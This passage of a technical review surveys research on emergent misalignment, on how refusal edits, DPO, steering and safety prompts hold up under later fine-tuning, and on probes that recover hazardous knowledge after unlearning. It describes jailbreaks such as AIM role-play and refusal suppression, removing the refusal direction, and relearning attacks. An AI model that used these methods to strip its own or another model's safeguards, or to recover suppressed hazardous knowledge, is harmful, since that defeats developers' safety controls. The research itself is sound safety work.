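A cosine of 0.17 also means that only about 3% of the shift's squared length lay along the persona direction. The rest may have little to do with misalignment, but a persona vector can leave out that much of a fine-tune. Vetter and colleagues found that bad training also suppressed features related to refusal, empathy and the model's identity as an assistant. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) argues that the ability to simulate characters itself deteriorates, based on the finding that misaligned models answered less consistently when repeatedly asked to play the same persona.

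How safely a model answers after bad training also depends on the question. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used hidden states from before the training to predict how safe the answers to each question would be afterwards. These predictions accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation between questions. A single direction with a single strength would not explain why the same model answers some questions more safely than others.

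Even the effect of opposing the persona direction during training is hard to predict. Drake and Eberstadt steered a smaller Qwen model away from the persona while training it on bad medical advice, and misalignment rose from 24.2% to 49.7%. They suggest that training compensated for the steering by making the model rely more on the persona. When Nadaf removed the persona directions, misalignment fell, perhaps because there was no longer a component along them for training to increase.

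### Whether prompts activate the same features

The most direct comparison would be to prompt one copy of a model to show a trait, fine-tune another copy to show it, and compare all the features that change. Nobody appears to have done this. The existing evidence suggests that the changes from prompting and fine-tuning partly match. GPT-4o's toxic persona feature, which fine-tuning increases, also activates on role-playing jailbreaks. The Gemma 3 feature that caused 62% misalignment activates on prompts that ask for an "evil" or "uncensored" mode. Removing Nadaf's directions, which came entirely from prompts, reduced misalignment caused by fine-tuning.

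Su and colleagues found that jailbreaks written to suit an evil character moved their fine-tuned model's hidden states along the evil vector, while direct harmful requests did not. But they measured those states during the responses, and they compared jailbreaks that succeeded with direct requests that failed. Malicious text and refusals would probably project differently on that vector whatever the prompt.

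Evidence also suggests that different ways of controlling a trait can work through different features. *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (2026) compared steering vectors with prompts optimised to reduce traits such as sycophancy. Steering activated many unrelated features. The most selective prompts mainly suppressed the features behind the trait, and often moved the hidden states at right angles to the steering vector.

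## Durability tests of alignment and steering under later fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a released model again, for instance to adapt it to medicine or improve its mathematics. This can make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the new data contains nothing harmful. Durability tests measure how much of an earlier intervention remains after the new fine-tuning. They show that DPO, steering and safety prompts can all lose much of their effect, and that an edit can remain in the weights after the behaviour it caused has disappeared.

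### Fine-tuning after a steering edit

In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) wrote steering into the weights of five chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, then fine-tuned all the weights on ordinary data. One edit removed the refusal direction completely from three Llama models, and by amounts that varied between layers from Qwen3-14B and SOLAR-10.7B. The other edit strengthened a direction for brevity to make answers shorter. Removing refusal makes a model less safe, but it is convenient to test because refusals are easy to count.

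For SFT, the researchers used 262,144 examples from OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset. They estimate about 0.1% of these, or roughly 260, were refusals. For RLHF, they used prompts from an Anthropic dataset and a reward model that gives harmful answers low scores.

Their measure of behavioural preservation compares refusal rates at three stages:

P = (R_original − R_fine-tuned) / (R_original − R_steered)

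P is 1 if the edit keeps its full effect and 0 if refusals return to their original rate. Llama-3-8B refused 98% of harmful requests originally, 4% after the edit and 45% after SFT, so P = (98 − 45) / (98 − 4) = 0.56. For brevity, average answer length replaces the refusal rate. The table shows the share of 100 harmful requests that each model refused:

| Model | Original | Refusal direction removed | Removed, then SFT | Removed, then RLHF | SFT without the edit |
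|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 8% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 1% | 99% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 3% | 96% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 14% | 98% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | 10% | 79% |

On average, the edit kept 31% of its effect after SFT (P = 0.31) and 98% after RLHF (P = 0.98). The last column is a control that shows the refusal rate when the unedited model received the same training. In SOLAR, refusals returned to their original rate after SFT, but the edit may still have had some effect, because the same training raised refusals to 79% in the unedited model.

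Brevity lasted better, with an average P of 0.73 after SFT and 1.03 after RLHF. The three Llama models kept their short answers after SFT, but SOLAR's answers grew from 72 tokens to 128, about their original length. Glass and colleagues conclude that steering fades when the training data counteracts it, since OpenOrca contains refusals but few examples that specifically encourage long answers. This explanation is plausible, but they did not vary the number of refusals in the data, and it does not explain why SOLAR lost its brevity.

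They also decline to compare SFT with RLHF, because the two runs used different data and settings. SFT gave the models written refusals to imitate. RLHF used only the prompts, so the reward model could reward a refusal only when an edited model produced one, which was rare. The RLHF runs were also shorter, at about 420 steps against 1,024, and used a tenth of the learning rate. Any of these differences could explain the gap between 69% and 2%.

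Other studies do not settle the question either. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) found that SFT made models substantially more harmful while reinforcement learning barely changed their safety, but its rewards came from automatic checks of whether answers were correct, not from human preferences. Even without human preferences, the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what it rewards. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey et al., 2026) tested versions of OLMo 3 7B trained with reinforcement learning without earlier SFT. The base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time, compared with 10.3% for the version trained to follow instructions and 55.7% for the version trained on general tasks.

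### The edit stayed in the weights

To find out whether SFT had brought refusals back by reversing the edit, Glass and colleagues calculated a vector recovery ratio:

ρ = (‖dᵀW_fine-tuned‖ − ‖dᵀW_steered‖) / (‖dᵀW_original‖ − ‖dᵀW_steered‖)

Here dᵀW is a row of numbers that determines how strongly each input to the matrix W affects its output along the steering direction d. ρ is 0 if the row is still as long as the edit left it, and 1 if it has returned to its original length. ρ averaged 0.004 across all 20 runs, so fine-tuning undid only 0.4% of the edit. Even in the runs where SFT followed refusal removal, the average was about 1%. Runs in which more of the old behaviour returned did not have significantly higher ρ.

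A row can also regain length without regaining its original pattern. Suppose dᵀW was (3, 4), with length 5, and the edit changed it to (0, 0). If fine-tuning then adds (0.04, −0.03), the new row has length 0.05 and ρ is 0.01. But the new row is at right angles to the old one, so none of the original pattern has returned. The real updates were similar in the runs that completely removed the refusal direction, where the cosine between the fine-tuning update along d and the original row averaged 0.071. A separate measure of how far fine-tuning reversed the whole edit averaged 0.09% and never exceeded 0.79%.

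A low ρ is not very surprising, because the fine-tuning changed all the weights very little. The update was on average 0.55% as large as the original weights along a random direction, and 1.21% along the steering direction. An update this small could not have restored much of the edit, but it can still change behaviour a great deal. DPO did so in GPT-2, even though the weights kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their original values.

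### How refusals could return

Glass and colleagues say the models work around the edit, but do not identify the mechanism. They suspect the restored refusals no longer depend on the original direction. If so, removing that direction again would not stop the refusals, but they did not test this.

Other experiments show that such a route is possible. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025), removing the refusal direction cut refusals by 70 to 80 percentage points in ordinary chat models. Models trained on longer refusals that gave reasons still refused more than 90% of harmful requests after the direction was removed. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) trained three models to have several refusal directions. In each model, any one of four to six directions was enough to push compliance with harmless requests below 80%. Both experiments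 were designed to create such routes, so they show only that ordinary SFT might create them by accident.

The model may also already have most of another mechanism for refusing. Zhao and colleagues found a harmfulness direction in Llama 2 that was nearly at right angles to the refusal direction, and adding it also caused refusals. If the edited models still represented harmfulness, SFT would only have had to link that representation to refusals again, which a few hundred examples could plausibly do.

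The refusal signal may also have returned along the original direction. Glass and colleagues measured weights rather than hidden states, and ρ treats all inputs to a matrix alike. If the inputs produced by harmful requests had a cosine of only 0.02 with the original row dᵀW, a new row only 2% as long but pointing straight along those inputs would write just as much along d when the model reads a harmful request. ρ would then be 0.02, even though the hidden states had regained their full refusal signal. Measuring hidden states along d before and after SFT would distinguish this possibility from recovery through other directions.

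After SFT, the edit was almost intact but most of its effect on refusals had gone, so checking that an edit is still in the weights can't replace testing the model's behaviour. Refusal behaviour can also persist while the representation behind it changes, so a stable refusal rate doesn't show that the mechanism is the same. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) found that instruction tuning rotated the refusal direction substantially in all three models it tested, most of all early in training and in the deeper layers. Yet in control runs by Glass and colleagues, unedited models refused about as often after instruction tuning as before it, or more often.

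### DPO and steering after the same fine-tuning

While Glass and colleagues tested edits that removed a safeguard, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) tested interventions meant to add one in *When Do Model Internals Help?*. They compared DPO with three kinds of steering on the chat models Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. Every method used the same 5,406 pairs of safe and unsafe responses, and the steering methods used the difference between the hidden states of the two responses in each pair.

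Two of the steering methods add a fixed vector, one taken from a difference of means and the other from a linear probe. The third, flow steering, trains a small neural network to shift the hidden states of unsafe responses towards those of safe ones. It applies this shift in three steps, and the shift depends on the hidden state.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 20,000 harmless examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca. They didn't repeat DPO, and they reused the old steering vectors and flow networks on the updated models. They tested two jailbreaks. AIM asks the model to play an amoral character, and refusal suppression tells it not to use the usual refusal phrases. The table gives averages over the three models. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that a model refused.

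| Method | AIM success, before | AIM, after | Refusal suppression success, before | Refusal suppression, after | Over-refusal, before | Over-refusal, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 41.1% | 73.5% | 28.8% | 39.4% | 20.5% | 16.9% |
| DPO | 2.7% | 43.6% | 1.7% | 14.9% | 27.7% | 17.5% |
| Flow steering | 30.8% | 60.2% | 19.8% | 35.8% | 28.1% | 30.8% |
| Difference of means | 40.7% | 73.9% | 29.1% | 39.8% | 21.7% | 16.4% |
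| Probe | 40.9% | 73.5% | 28.9% | 39.1% | 20.3% | 16.4% |

After fine-tuning, attack success under AIM rose most for DPO, by 40.9 percentage points, but DPO was still the safest method. Under refusal suppression, attack success rose slightly more for flow steering (15.9 points) than for DPO (13.2). The two fixed vectors had almost no effect before fine-tuning, so their results are weak evidence about durability.

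The rise in attack success also overstates how much of DPO's effect was lost, because harmless fine-tuning made the untreated models less safe too. Under AIM, DPO's advantage over the untreated models shrank from 38.4 points to 29.9, so about 78% remained, compared with about 90% under refusal suppression. Flow steering's advantage grew from 10.3 points to 13.3 under AIM but shrank from 9.0 to 3.6 under refusal suppression.

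Individual models differed widely from these averages. In Qwen2.5-14B, later fine-tuning raised the AIM attack's success rate from 6.7% to 86.9% in the DPO-trained model and from 23.3% to 96.2% in the untreated model. DPO therefore lost nearly all its practical value against this attack. In the DPO-trained Llama-3.1-8B, the rate rose only from 0% to 2.9%.

The durability of flow steering depended heavily on the layer. At layer 16 of the Llama model, AIM's success rate fell from 15.3% to 9.9% after fine-tuning. At layer 8, flow steering blocked AIM better at first, holding its success rate to 7.7%, but the rate rose to 71.2% after fine-tuning. How well an intervention works at first is thus a poor guide to how long it will last. Guan and colleagues note that some of their experiments used a single training run and that their attacks did not adapt to the safeguards.

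DPO's higher over-refusal came mainly from the smallest model, where DPO raised the rate from 47.6% to 69.2% before the harmless fine-tuning. After that fine-tuning, the DPO version of this model refused 32.4% of harmless requests, so part of what the fine-tuning removed was excessive caution. Flow steering's over-refusal rate stayed high, at 63.2% before the fine-tuning and 63.6% after.

Guan and colleagues also varied the amount of training data for Qwen2.5-1.5B and measured the success rate under refusal suppression, without later fine-tuning. The untreated model's success rate was 34.9%. The original data was larger but less consistent than the filtered data, in which every prompt had one safe and one unsafe response.

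| Data | Pairs | DPO | Flow steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 200 | 33.5% | 27.4% |
| Filtered | 500 | 28.8% | 27.6% |
| Filtered | 1,000 | 24.0% | 26.3% |
| Filtered | 5,406 | 0.3% | 25.6% |
| Original | 5,000 | 25.0% | 35.3% |
| Original | 63,094 | 9.9% | 35.3% |

Flow steering did better than DPO with up to 500 filtered pairs but gained little from more data. DPO kept improving, and did better with 5,406 filtered pairs than with all 63,094 original pairs. The fixed vectors stayed near the untreated rate at every data size. These results cover initial safety, so they do not show whether more data also makes DPO more durable.

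### Why refusals fade after harmless training

Refusals can fade much faster than in the experiments by Guan and colleagues. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) trained a Mistral model with safety DPO, after which it gave harmful answers to only 0.06% of direct harmful requests. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the rate to 75.4%. When Guan and colleagues used direct requests, the average rate for their DPO models rose only from 0.4% to 3.6%. One likely reason is that Guan and colleagues' models had already gone through safety training before DPO, whereas Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose models with little prior safety training.

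Zhang and colleagues attribute the fragility to formulaic refusals. A model can learn to give the same apology to every harmful request without connecting it to the request's content. In their experiments, models learned fixed refusals about as quickly as an arbitrary fixed sentence. At the start of training, both also required similarly strong changes to the output layer, with gradient norms of 58.6 and 54.4, compared with 7.3 for responses that discussed the particular request.

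Safety training held up somewhat better under later fine-tuning when models were trained on answers that explain why a request is harmful, instead of on fixed refusals. In Llama-3-8B, the rate of harmful answers after later fine-tuning was 60.6% with explanations and 79.8% with fixed refusals. Before that fine-tuning, the rates were 35.1% and 41.9%, so the gap grew from about 7 points to 19. But the rate with explanations still rose by 25.5 points, about two thirds of the 37.9-point rise with fixed refusals. For Mistral, a version of DPO built on the same idea reduced the final rate only from 75.4% to 71.3%.

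Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, looked for the cause inside a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on medical data. At layer 13, the output of the attention and MLP blocks along the refusal direction was about a quarter smaller than in the original model. Almost all of this loss came from changes in the inputs from earlier layers rather than changes to the layer's own weights. As in the steering experiment, a behaviour can weaken while the weights that carry it stay nearly the same, because the change happens elsewhere.

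Chhabra and colleagues then used the original model's refusal direction, r, to edit the fine-tuned model:

W ← W + α·rrᵀΠW

Π keeps only the part of the layer's output that is most active on harmful requests, which limits the effect on harmless ones. In a version of Gemma 2 fine-tuned on finance, harmful answers fell from 21% to 0% on direct requests and from 71.8% to 7.0% on finance-related requests, while false refusals rose by 1.3 percentage points. The old direction could still cause refusals, so fine-tuning had weakened the signal but left the model able to respond to it. The improvement was smaller for other models. In Llama 2 fine-tuned on finance, harmful answers to finance-related requests fell only from 8.5% to 7.1%.

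Directions for harmless behaviour also transfer between related models. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) found that a vector from a base model induced backtracking in its reasoning-trained version about as effectively as a vector from that version itself. But transfer is often only partial. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), vectors trained on fine-tuned relatives of base models produced 28% to 74% of the improvement in mathematics that vectors trained on the base models themselves produced. Recomputing a steering vector after fine-tuning may therefore work better than reusing the old one.

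The size of any safety loss also depends on how researchers measure it. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) found surprisingly large variation in safety scores after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that the same kind of harmless fine-tuning could appear to improve or reduce safety, depending on the benchmark and the judge. It also warns that training on yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers can leave a model unable to write coherent free-form text, which distorts its safety score.

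### Whether safety prompts keep working

A safety prompt doesn't persist between conversations, so someone must supply it in each one. Wu (2025), in *On representation steering*, estimates that a 400-token prompt adds well under 1% to the computation once a conversation reaches a few thousand tokens. Fine-tuning can't erase the prompt, but it can change how the model responds to it.

Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, tested this by using a safety prompt during fine-tuning, during testing, in both or in neither. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo on grade-school mathematics, and Llama 2 also on OpenOrca. The table shows how often 400 direct harmful requests received an answer with the highest harmfulness score:

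| Safety prompt in fine-tuning | Safety prompt in testing | Llama 2, mathematics | GPT-3.5, mathematics | Llama 2, OpenOrca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | no | 2.75% | 27.25% | 2.75% |
| Not fine-tuned | yes | 0.00% | 0.75% | 0.75% |
| no | no | 11.00% | 22.75% | 36.25% |
| no | yes | 1.08% | 4.50% | 2.50% |
| yes | no | 6.83% | 36.25% | 18.50% |
| yes | yes | 18.08% | 27.00% | 21.50% |

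The safety prompt kept most of its effect when the developer added it only after fine-tuning, but lost most of it when the developer also used it during fine-tuning. In that case, Llama 2's results were worse with the prompt than without it. Switching to a differently worded safety prompt for testing did not fully solve the problem.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that a model is most likely to show habits from fine-tuning when its input has the same format as the training data. If the safety prompt precedes thousands of mathematics problems in the fine-tuning data, all of them answered, the prompt may become a cue to answer. They say they do not yet understand the mechanism. Zheng and colleagues found that safety prompts shift hidden states towards refusal, so fine-tuning with the prompt present may weaken that shift or the model's response to it. Nobody appears to have compared the shift before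 and after such fine-tuning.

Llama 2 solved slightly fewer mathematics problems when the prompt appeared only in testing (30.0%) than when it appeared in both fine-tuning and testing (33.5%). Using the prompt only in testing also protected against harmful requests that resemble the training data. Lyu and colleagues had GPT-4 write 100 questions that begin as mathematics problems and end with a harmful request. These succeeded 38% of the time when the prompt was present in both stages and 5% of the time when it was present only in testing. Adding refusals to the fine-tuning data lowered these rates to 12% and 4%.

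These models date from 2023, and the method works only if the developer controls the prompt. Anyone who downloads an open model can leave the prompt out, so Latif and colleagues reverse the method, using a safety prompt during safety training and removing it for testing. After this training, VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, produced unsafe output less often without the prompt and largely kept its accuracy in mathematics. The safer behaviour no longer needs the prompt, but it is stored in the weights, so later fine-tuning could weaken it as it weakened the effects of DPO.

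## Probing studies of hazardous knowledge after unlearning

Unlearning, unlike DPO, steering and safety prompts, aims to remove knowledge. If it succeeded, a probe would find no more about the forgotten material in the unlearned model than in a model that never saw it. Probes often recover more of this material than the unlearned model gives in its answers. It is less clear how much of this the model retained, because the main study did not probe a model that lacked the knowledge for comparison.

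### How the main methods work

Gradient ascent raises the ordinary training loss on the forget set. That loss is −log π, where π is the probability the model gives to a text, and it has no upper limit, so the process has no natural stopping point. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) shows that in a simple classifier the updates stay about the same size even after the model has stopped predicting the forgotten label. In language models, gradient ascent causes what the paper calls catastrophic collapse, in which general ability drops to zero and the output turns to gibberish.

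Their alternative, negative preference optimization (NPO), is DPO without the preferred response. It treats each text in the forget set as a rejected response and minimises

(2/β) · log[1 + (π/π_ref)^β]

where π_ref is the original model's probability for the text and β is a positive constant. The resulting update is the gradient ascent update multiplied by a weight:

w = 2π^β / (π^β + π_ref^β)

At the start π equals π_ref, so w is 1 and the two methods make the same update. With β = 1, w falls to about 0.02 once the text has a hundredth of its original probability, and training on that text almost stops. This prevents the collapse, but because w depends only on the output, NPO almost stops training on an improbable text regardless of what the hidden states still encode.

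Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on hidden states directly. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, choose a layer and a random vector u of length one, which stays the same throughout training. They then fine-tune the model to minimise

‖h_new − c·u‖² on hazardous text, plus α‖h_new − h_old‖² on ordinary text

Here h_old and h_new are a token's hidden states at that layer in the original and the fine-tuned model, and c and α are constants. RMU updates only the chosen layer and the two before it. It combines fine-tuning with steering, because it trains the weights to push hidden states towards a large random vector when the text is hazardous. To do this, the model must still distinguish hazardous text from ordinary text, at least by subject, so RMU depends on something close to harm recognition.

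If training reached its target exactly, every token of a hazardous text would have the hidden state c·u at the chosen layer. These identical states would carry no information about the text, and neither would the later layers, which have no other input. A probe can therefore find information in these layers only to the extent that training falls short of the target.

A less destructive target can lower test scores just as much. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, trained the chat model Zephyr 7B towards h_old + c·u, the original hidden state plus a fixed multiple of a random vector. Reaching this target would shift every hazardous state by the same amount and erase nothing at that layer. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity still fell from 54.4% to 25.6%, about the level of guessing. With a truthfulness direction in place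 of the random vector, accuracy fell to 28.2%. The model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, also rose from 39.0% to 44.9%, so the vector used to suppress one subject can change answers about others.

### What the benchmarks test

WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is the standard test for unlearning hazardous knowledge. It has about 4,000 four-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, which experts wrote at a cost of more than $200,000. To keep the benchmark itself from being dangerous, the questions cover precursors and components of hazardous knowledge and leave out the most sensitive details. Li and colleagues ran RMU on scientific papers and documents from GitHub, not on the questions, and did not try to unlearn chemistry. The table shows accuracy before and after RMU, with MMLU as the measure of general knowledge:

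| Model | Biology, before | Biology, after | Cybersecurity, before | Cybersecurity, after | MMLU, before | MMLU, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 63.7% | 31.2% | 44.0% | 28.2% | 58.1% | 57.1% |
| Yi 34B | 75.3% | 30.7% | 49.7% | 29.0% | 72.6% | 70.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8% | 34.0% | 52.0% | 30.8% | 68.2% | 67.1% |

The drop on MMLU is small overall but larger in neighbouring subjects, including introductory virology and computer security. RMU has nevertheless remained the usual baseline. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) still compares its method with RMU on WMDP.

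Li and colleagues recognised that a model might keep knowledge that does not appear in its answers. They trained a linear probe at every layer to pick the right option out of four, using half of the questions, and tested it on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than chance, which appeared to show that the knowledge was gone from the hidden states too.

TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, uses facts that no model could have learned elsewhere. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them, then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Because the fine-tuning is short, researchers can also train the ideal comparison, a model fine-tuned only on the remaining authors. Zhang and colleagues used a statistical test to compare the unlearned models' outputs with those of this retrained model. When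 the task was to forget 10% of the authors, NPO combined with ordinary training on the others was the only method that passed while keeping most of the model's general ability. Passing means that the test detected no difference in outputs, but the hidden states might still differ.

MUSE covers news articles and books. In its verbatim memory test, a model continues an article from its opening and is scored on how closely the continuation matches the original. In a separate knowledge test, the model answers questions about the content. MUSE and TOFU use harmless material, so only WMDP is directly relevant to hazardous knowledge.

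### When the output layer ignores a direction

Hidden states can carry information that never reaches the output. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, prove a theorem about one way this can happen. A model's output layer turns its last hidden state R into logits WR + b, one per token, and the softmax function turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …]

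Adding the same constant k to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by exp(k). For example, logits of (2, 1, 0) and (7, 6, 5) both give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Moving the hidden state along a direction v adds a multiple of Wv to the logits, so the output stays the same if every entry of Wv is the same number. Reisizadeh and colleagues call v ε-insensitive if every entry of Wv lies within ε of some common value.

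Let S be the sensitive content, such as the correct answer to a question, expressed as a numerical variable. The theorem splits the hidden state into parts:

R = r₀ + (μ_S + ζ)v + ξ

r₀ is the average hidden state, and μ_S is the average position along v for content S. The remaining variation along v is ζ, and ξ is everything at right angles to v. The theorem then gives two bounds in terms of mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

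I(S; R) ≥ ½ log[1 + N(μ_S)/τ²]

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² · Var(μ_S)

Z is the token the model produces, C is the text it has read so far, and τ² is the variance of ζ. N is the entropy power, a measure of spread that equals the variance for a normally distributed quantity. The first bound is a lower limit on how much the hidden state reveals about S, and does not contain ε. The second is an upper limit on how much the next token reveals about S, and shrinks to zero as ε does.

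If μ_S is normally distributed with variance 1, and τ² and ε are both 0.01, the hidden state carries at least 3.3 bits of information about the sensitive content, while the output carries at most 0.00014 bits.

The first bound comes from looking only at the position along v, which is μ_S plus noise. The second comes from comparing two possible contents, s and s′, whose logits differ by (μ_s − μ_s′)Wv. After the constant part cancels, no logit differs by more than ε|μ_s − μ_s′|, and the KL divergence between the two output distributions is at most half the square of this limit. Averaging over all pairs gives ε² times the variance of μ_S.

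The proof relies on the strong assumptions that ζ is normally distributed and that both ζ and ξ are independent of the content and the context. If ξ is independent of S, no other direction carries information about the content, but Shah and colleagues found that information about harm survived the removal of a direction. In an ordinary transformer, the context also fully determines the hidden state, so no part of that state can vary independently of the context. The first bound also falls to zero if S has only a few possible values, such as four answer options, because the entropy power is then zero.

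The central point doesn't depend on these assumptions, because softmax cancels any constant shift in the logits. But the theorem shows only that suppression without erasure is possible, not that unlearning creates insensitive directions. An unlearning method could instead alter the later layers so that information in the middle of the network never reaches the last hidden state.

### Generative probes

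To see what real unlearned models retain, Reisizadeh and colleagues gave each layer a new output matrix, initialized as a copy of the model's own output layer. They trained each matrix on 80% of the forget-set examples to produce the correct answers from that layer's hidden states, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, and tested it on the other 20%.

This generative probe multiplies a hidden state by a single matrix, as an ordinary linear probe does. But its task is to write out an answer, choosing each token from the whole vocabulary after the model has processed the answer so far.

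| Benchmark | Model | Unlearning methods | Task for the probe | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | NPO, SimNPO, RMU | Answer questions about 20 authors | Does the answer imply the correct one? |
| MUSE, news | Llama 2 7B | GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, SURE, SAM | Continue articles and answer questions | Overlap with the correct text |
| WMDP, biology | Zephyr 7B | GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, RMU | Answer questions without seeing options | Grade from a language model |

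GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. SimNPO is a simplified version of NPO, and SAM adapts NPO to resist relearning.

On TOFU, nearly all the methods left models that leaked more from their hidden states than from their outputs. On MUSE, probes at several layers recovered a significant amount of verbatim text, and probes at the final layers answered more questions correctly than the models did. In one example, the models were asked what year the entertainer Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party. Models unlearned with NPO, SAM and SimNPO answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, but probes at layer 28 of all three gave the correct year, 2005.

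The unlearning was far from complete even at the output. On the MUSE questions, the original model scored 63.7 and the unlearned models scored between 38.7 and 53.4. On TOFU, the original scored only 26.7, and the three methods lowered this to between 15.6 and 18.6. The methods therefore suppressed the knowledge only partially at the output, and even less inside the model.

The most striking reversal was on WMDP, where generative probes recovered substantially more from RMU than from SimNPO or NPO. RMU had passed the linear probes and had the lowest multiple-choice accuracy, at 31.2% against 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO. Reisizadeh and colleagues point out that a model can fail a multiple-choice question if unlearning only disturbs the ranking of a few tokens at one position. The same weakness probably affects the four-way linear probe, which has to predict a letter from A to D and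 can succeed only if the hidden state already contains the result of comparing the options. RMU may disrupt that comparison and still leave the facts available.

### The missing comparison

Reisizadeh and colleagues probed the original and unlearned models but not a model that had never seen the data, so some of the apparent leakage may be knowledge that the probe acquired in its own training. For the TOFU model, they trained the output matrix, which has about 263 million entries, on 320 questions and answers.

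Testing on held-out questions rules out simple memorisation of the answers, but a probe could still guess some of them in other ways. Unless the data were split by author, the probe was trained on other questions about the same people, which could help it guess a birthplace or a genre. It could also learn the usual form of an answer. On WMDP, a model with ordinary biological knowledge might earn partial credit without having any of the hazardous details.

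The missing control would take little compute for TOFU and MUSE, where the researchers could fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on the retain set alone and probe it in the same way. For WMDP, they would have to pretrain a model again without the hazardous texts. Comparisons between methods on the same benchmark are somewhat more reliable than the absolute scores because every probe had the same training examples, but some methods may still leave hidden states that are easier for a new probe to learn from.

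*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal research note from 2024, provides separate evidence about RMU that involves no training. It found that the length of the hidden states in the RMU version of Zephyr 7B jumped at layer 8 when the prompt was hazardous. The note estimated the added vector, once for biology and once for cybersecurity, by subtracting the original model's average hidden state from the RMU model's. Removing these two directions made the output coherent again and restored about 71% of the lost accuracy in biology and about 45% in cybersecurity.

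Two directions hold far too little information to supply hundreds of facts, so the model must have kept the knowledge behind the restored answers. The rest of the accuracy may not have returned because RMU destroyed some knowledge, or because it altered neurons that the model needs to use that knowledge. The note suggests the second explanation, but its preliminary tests were inconclusive. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) gives a related reason for RMU's weakness. The method's training signal has large components along the directions in which hidden states vary most, and changes there are easy to reverse.

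### Training against the probes

Reisizadeh and colleagues also propose a remedy, Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression (PARS). It trains generative probes at four layers alongside the model and adds their failure to the model's objective:

minimise: forget loss + α · retain loss − β · average loss of the best probes

PARS uses the forget loss from NPO. Because of the minus sign, training favors changes that make even the best probes predict the forgotten text badly. PARS took about two hours longer than NPO on each benchmark and needed more memory.

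The table shows how much the models recalled before and after 75 steps of relearning on part of the forget set. Lower scores mean less recall.

| Method | TOFU, before | TOFU, after | MUSE verbatim, before | MUSE verbatim, after | MUSE questions, before | MUSE questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.7 | – | 56.3 | – | 63.7 | – |
| NPO | 18.6 | 20.4 | 0.3 | 41.5 | 41.3 | 50.1 |
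| SimNPO | 15.6 | 22.4 | 13.9 | 78.9 | 47.1 | 52.7 |
| SAM | – | – | 0.0 | 41.3 | 42.3 | 50.1 |
| PARS | 13.0 | 20.4 | 0.9 | 26.8 | 40.1 | 45.3 |

PARS did best on verbatim text. After relearning, it scored 26.8, compared with 41.3 for SAM, the baseline designed to resist relearning. The paper's table implies reductions of 35% on verbatim text and 10% on the questions, but its text gives 61% and 19%. On TOFU, PARS started with a lower score than NPO but lost that advantage after relearning, when both scored 20.4.

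Relearning raised SimNPO's verbatim score to 78.9, well above the original model's 56.3, so the extra training must have taught the model text that it had not recalled before. A lower score after relearning may therefore reflect slower learning as well as less retained knowledge.

Other results also suggest that PARS leaves much of the knowledge in the model. When Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled 64 answers per question on TOFU, the leakage score was 73.7 for PARS and 84.3 for the original model. Some of those answers could be lucky guesses, and comparison with a retrained model would again help estimate how many.

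PARS also scored −104.6 on a test of whether a model has memorised a text, while the other methods scored between −3.1 and −6.3. The paper treats lower scores as better, but a model that was never trained on the text should not assign it such a low probability. A score that extreme could itself reveal what the developer tried to remove.

Low probe scores for PARS would be weak evidence of erasure, because the method trains against the same kind of probe and could leave the information in a form that such probes miss. Resistance to relearning is a more independent test. Reisizadeh and colleagues did not try PARS on WMDP, so its effect on hazardous knowledge is unknown.

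### Image classifiers with a retrained baseline

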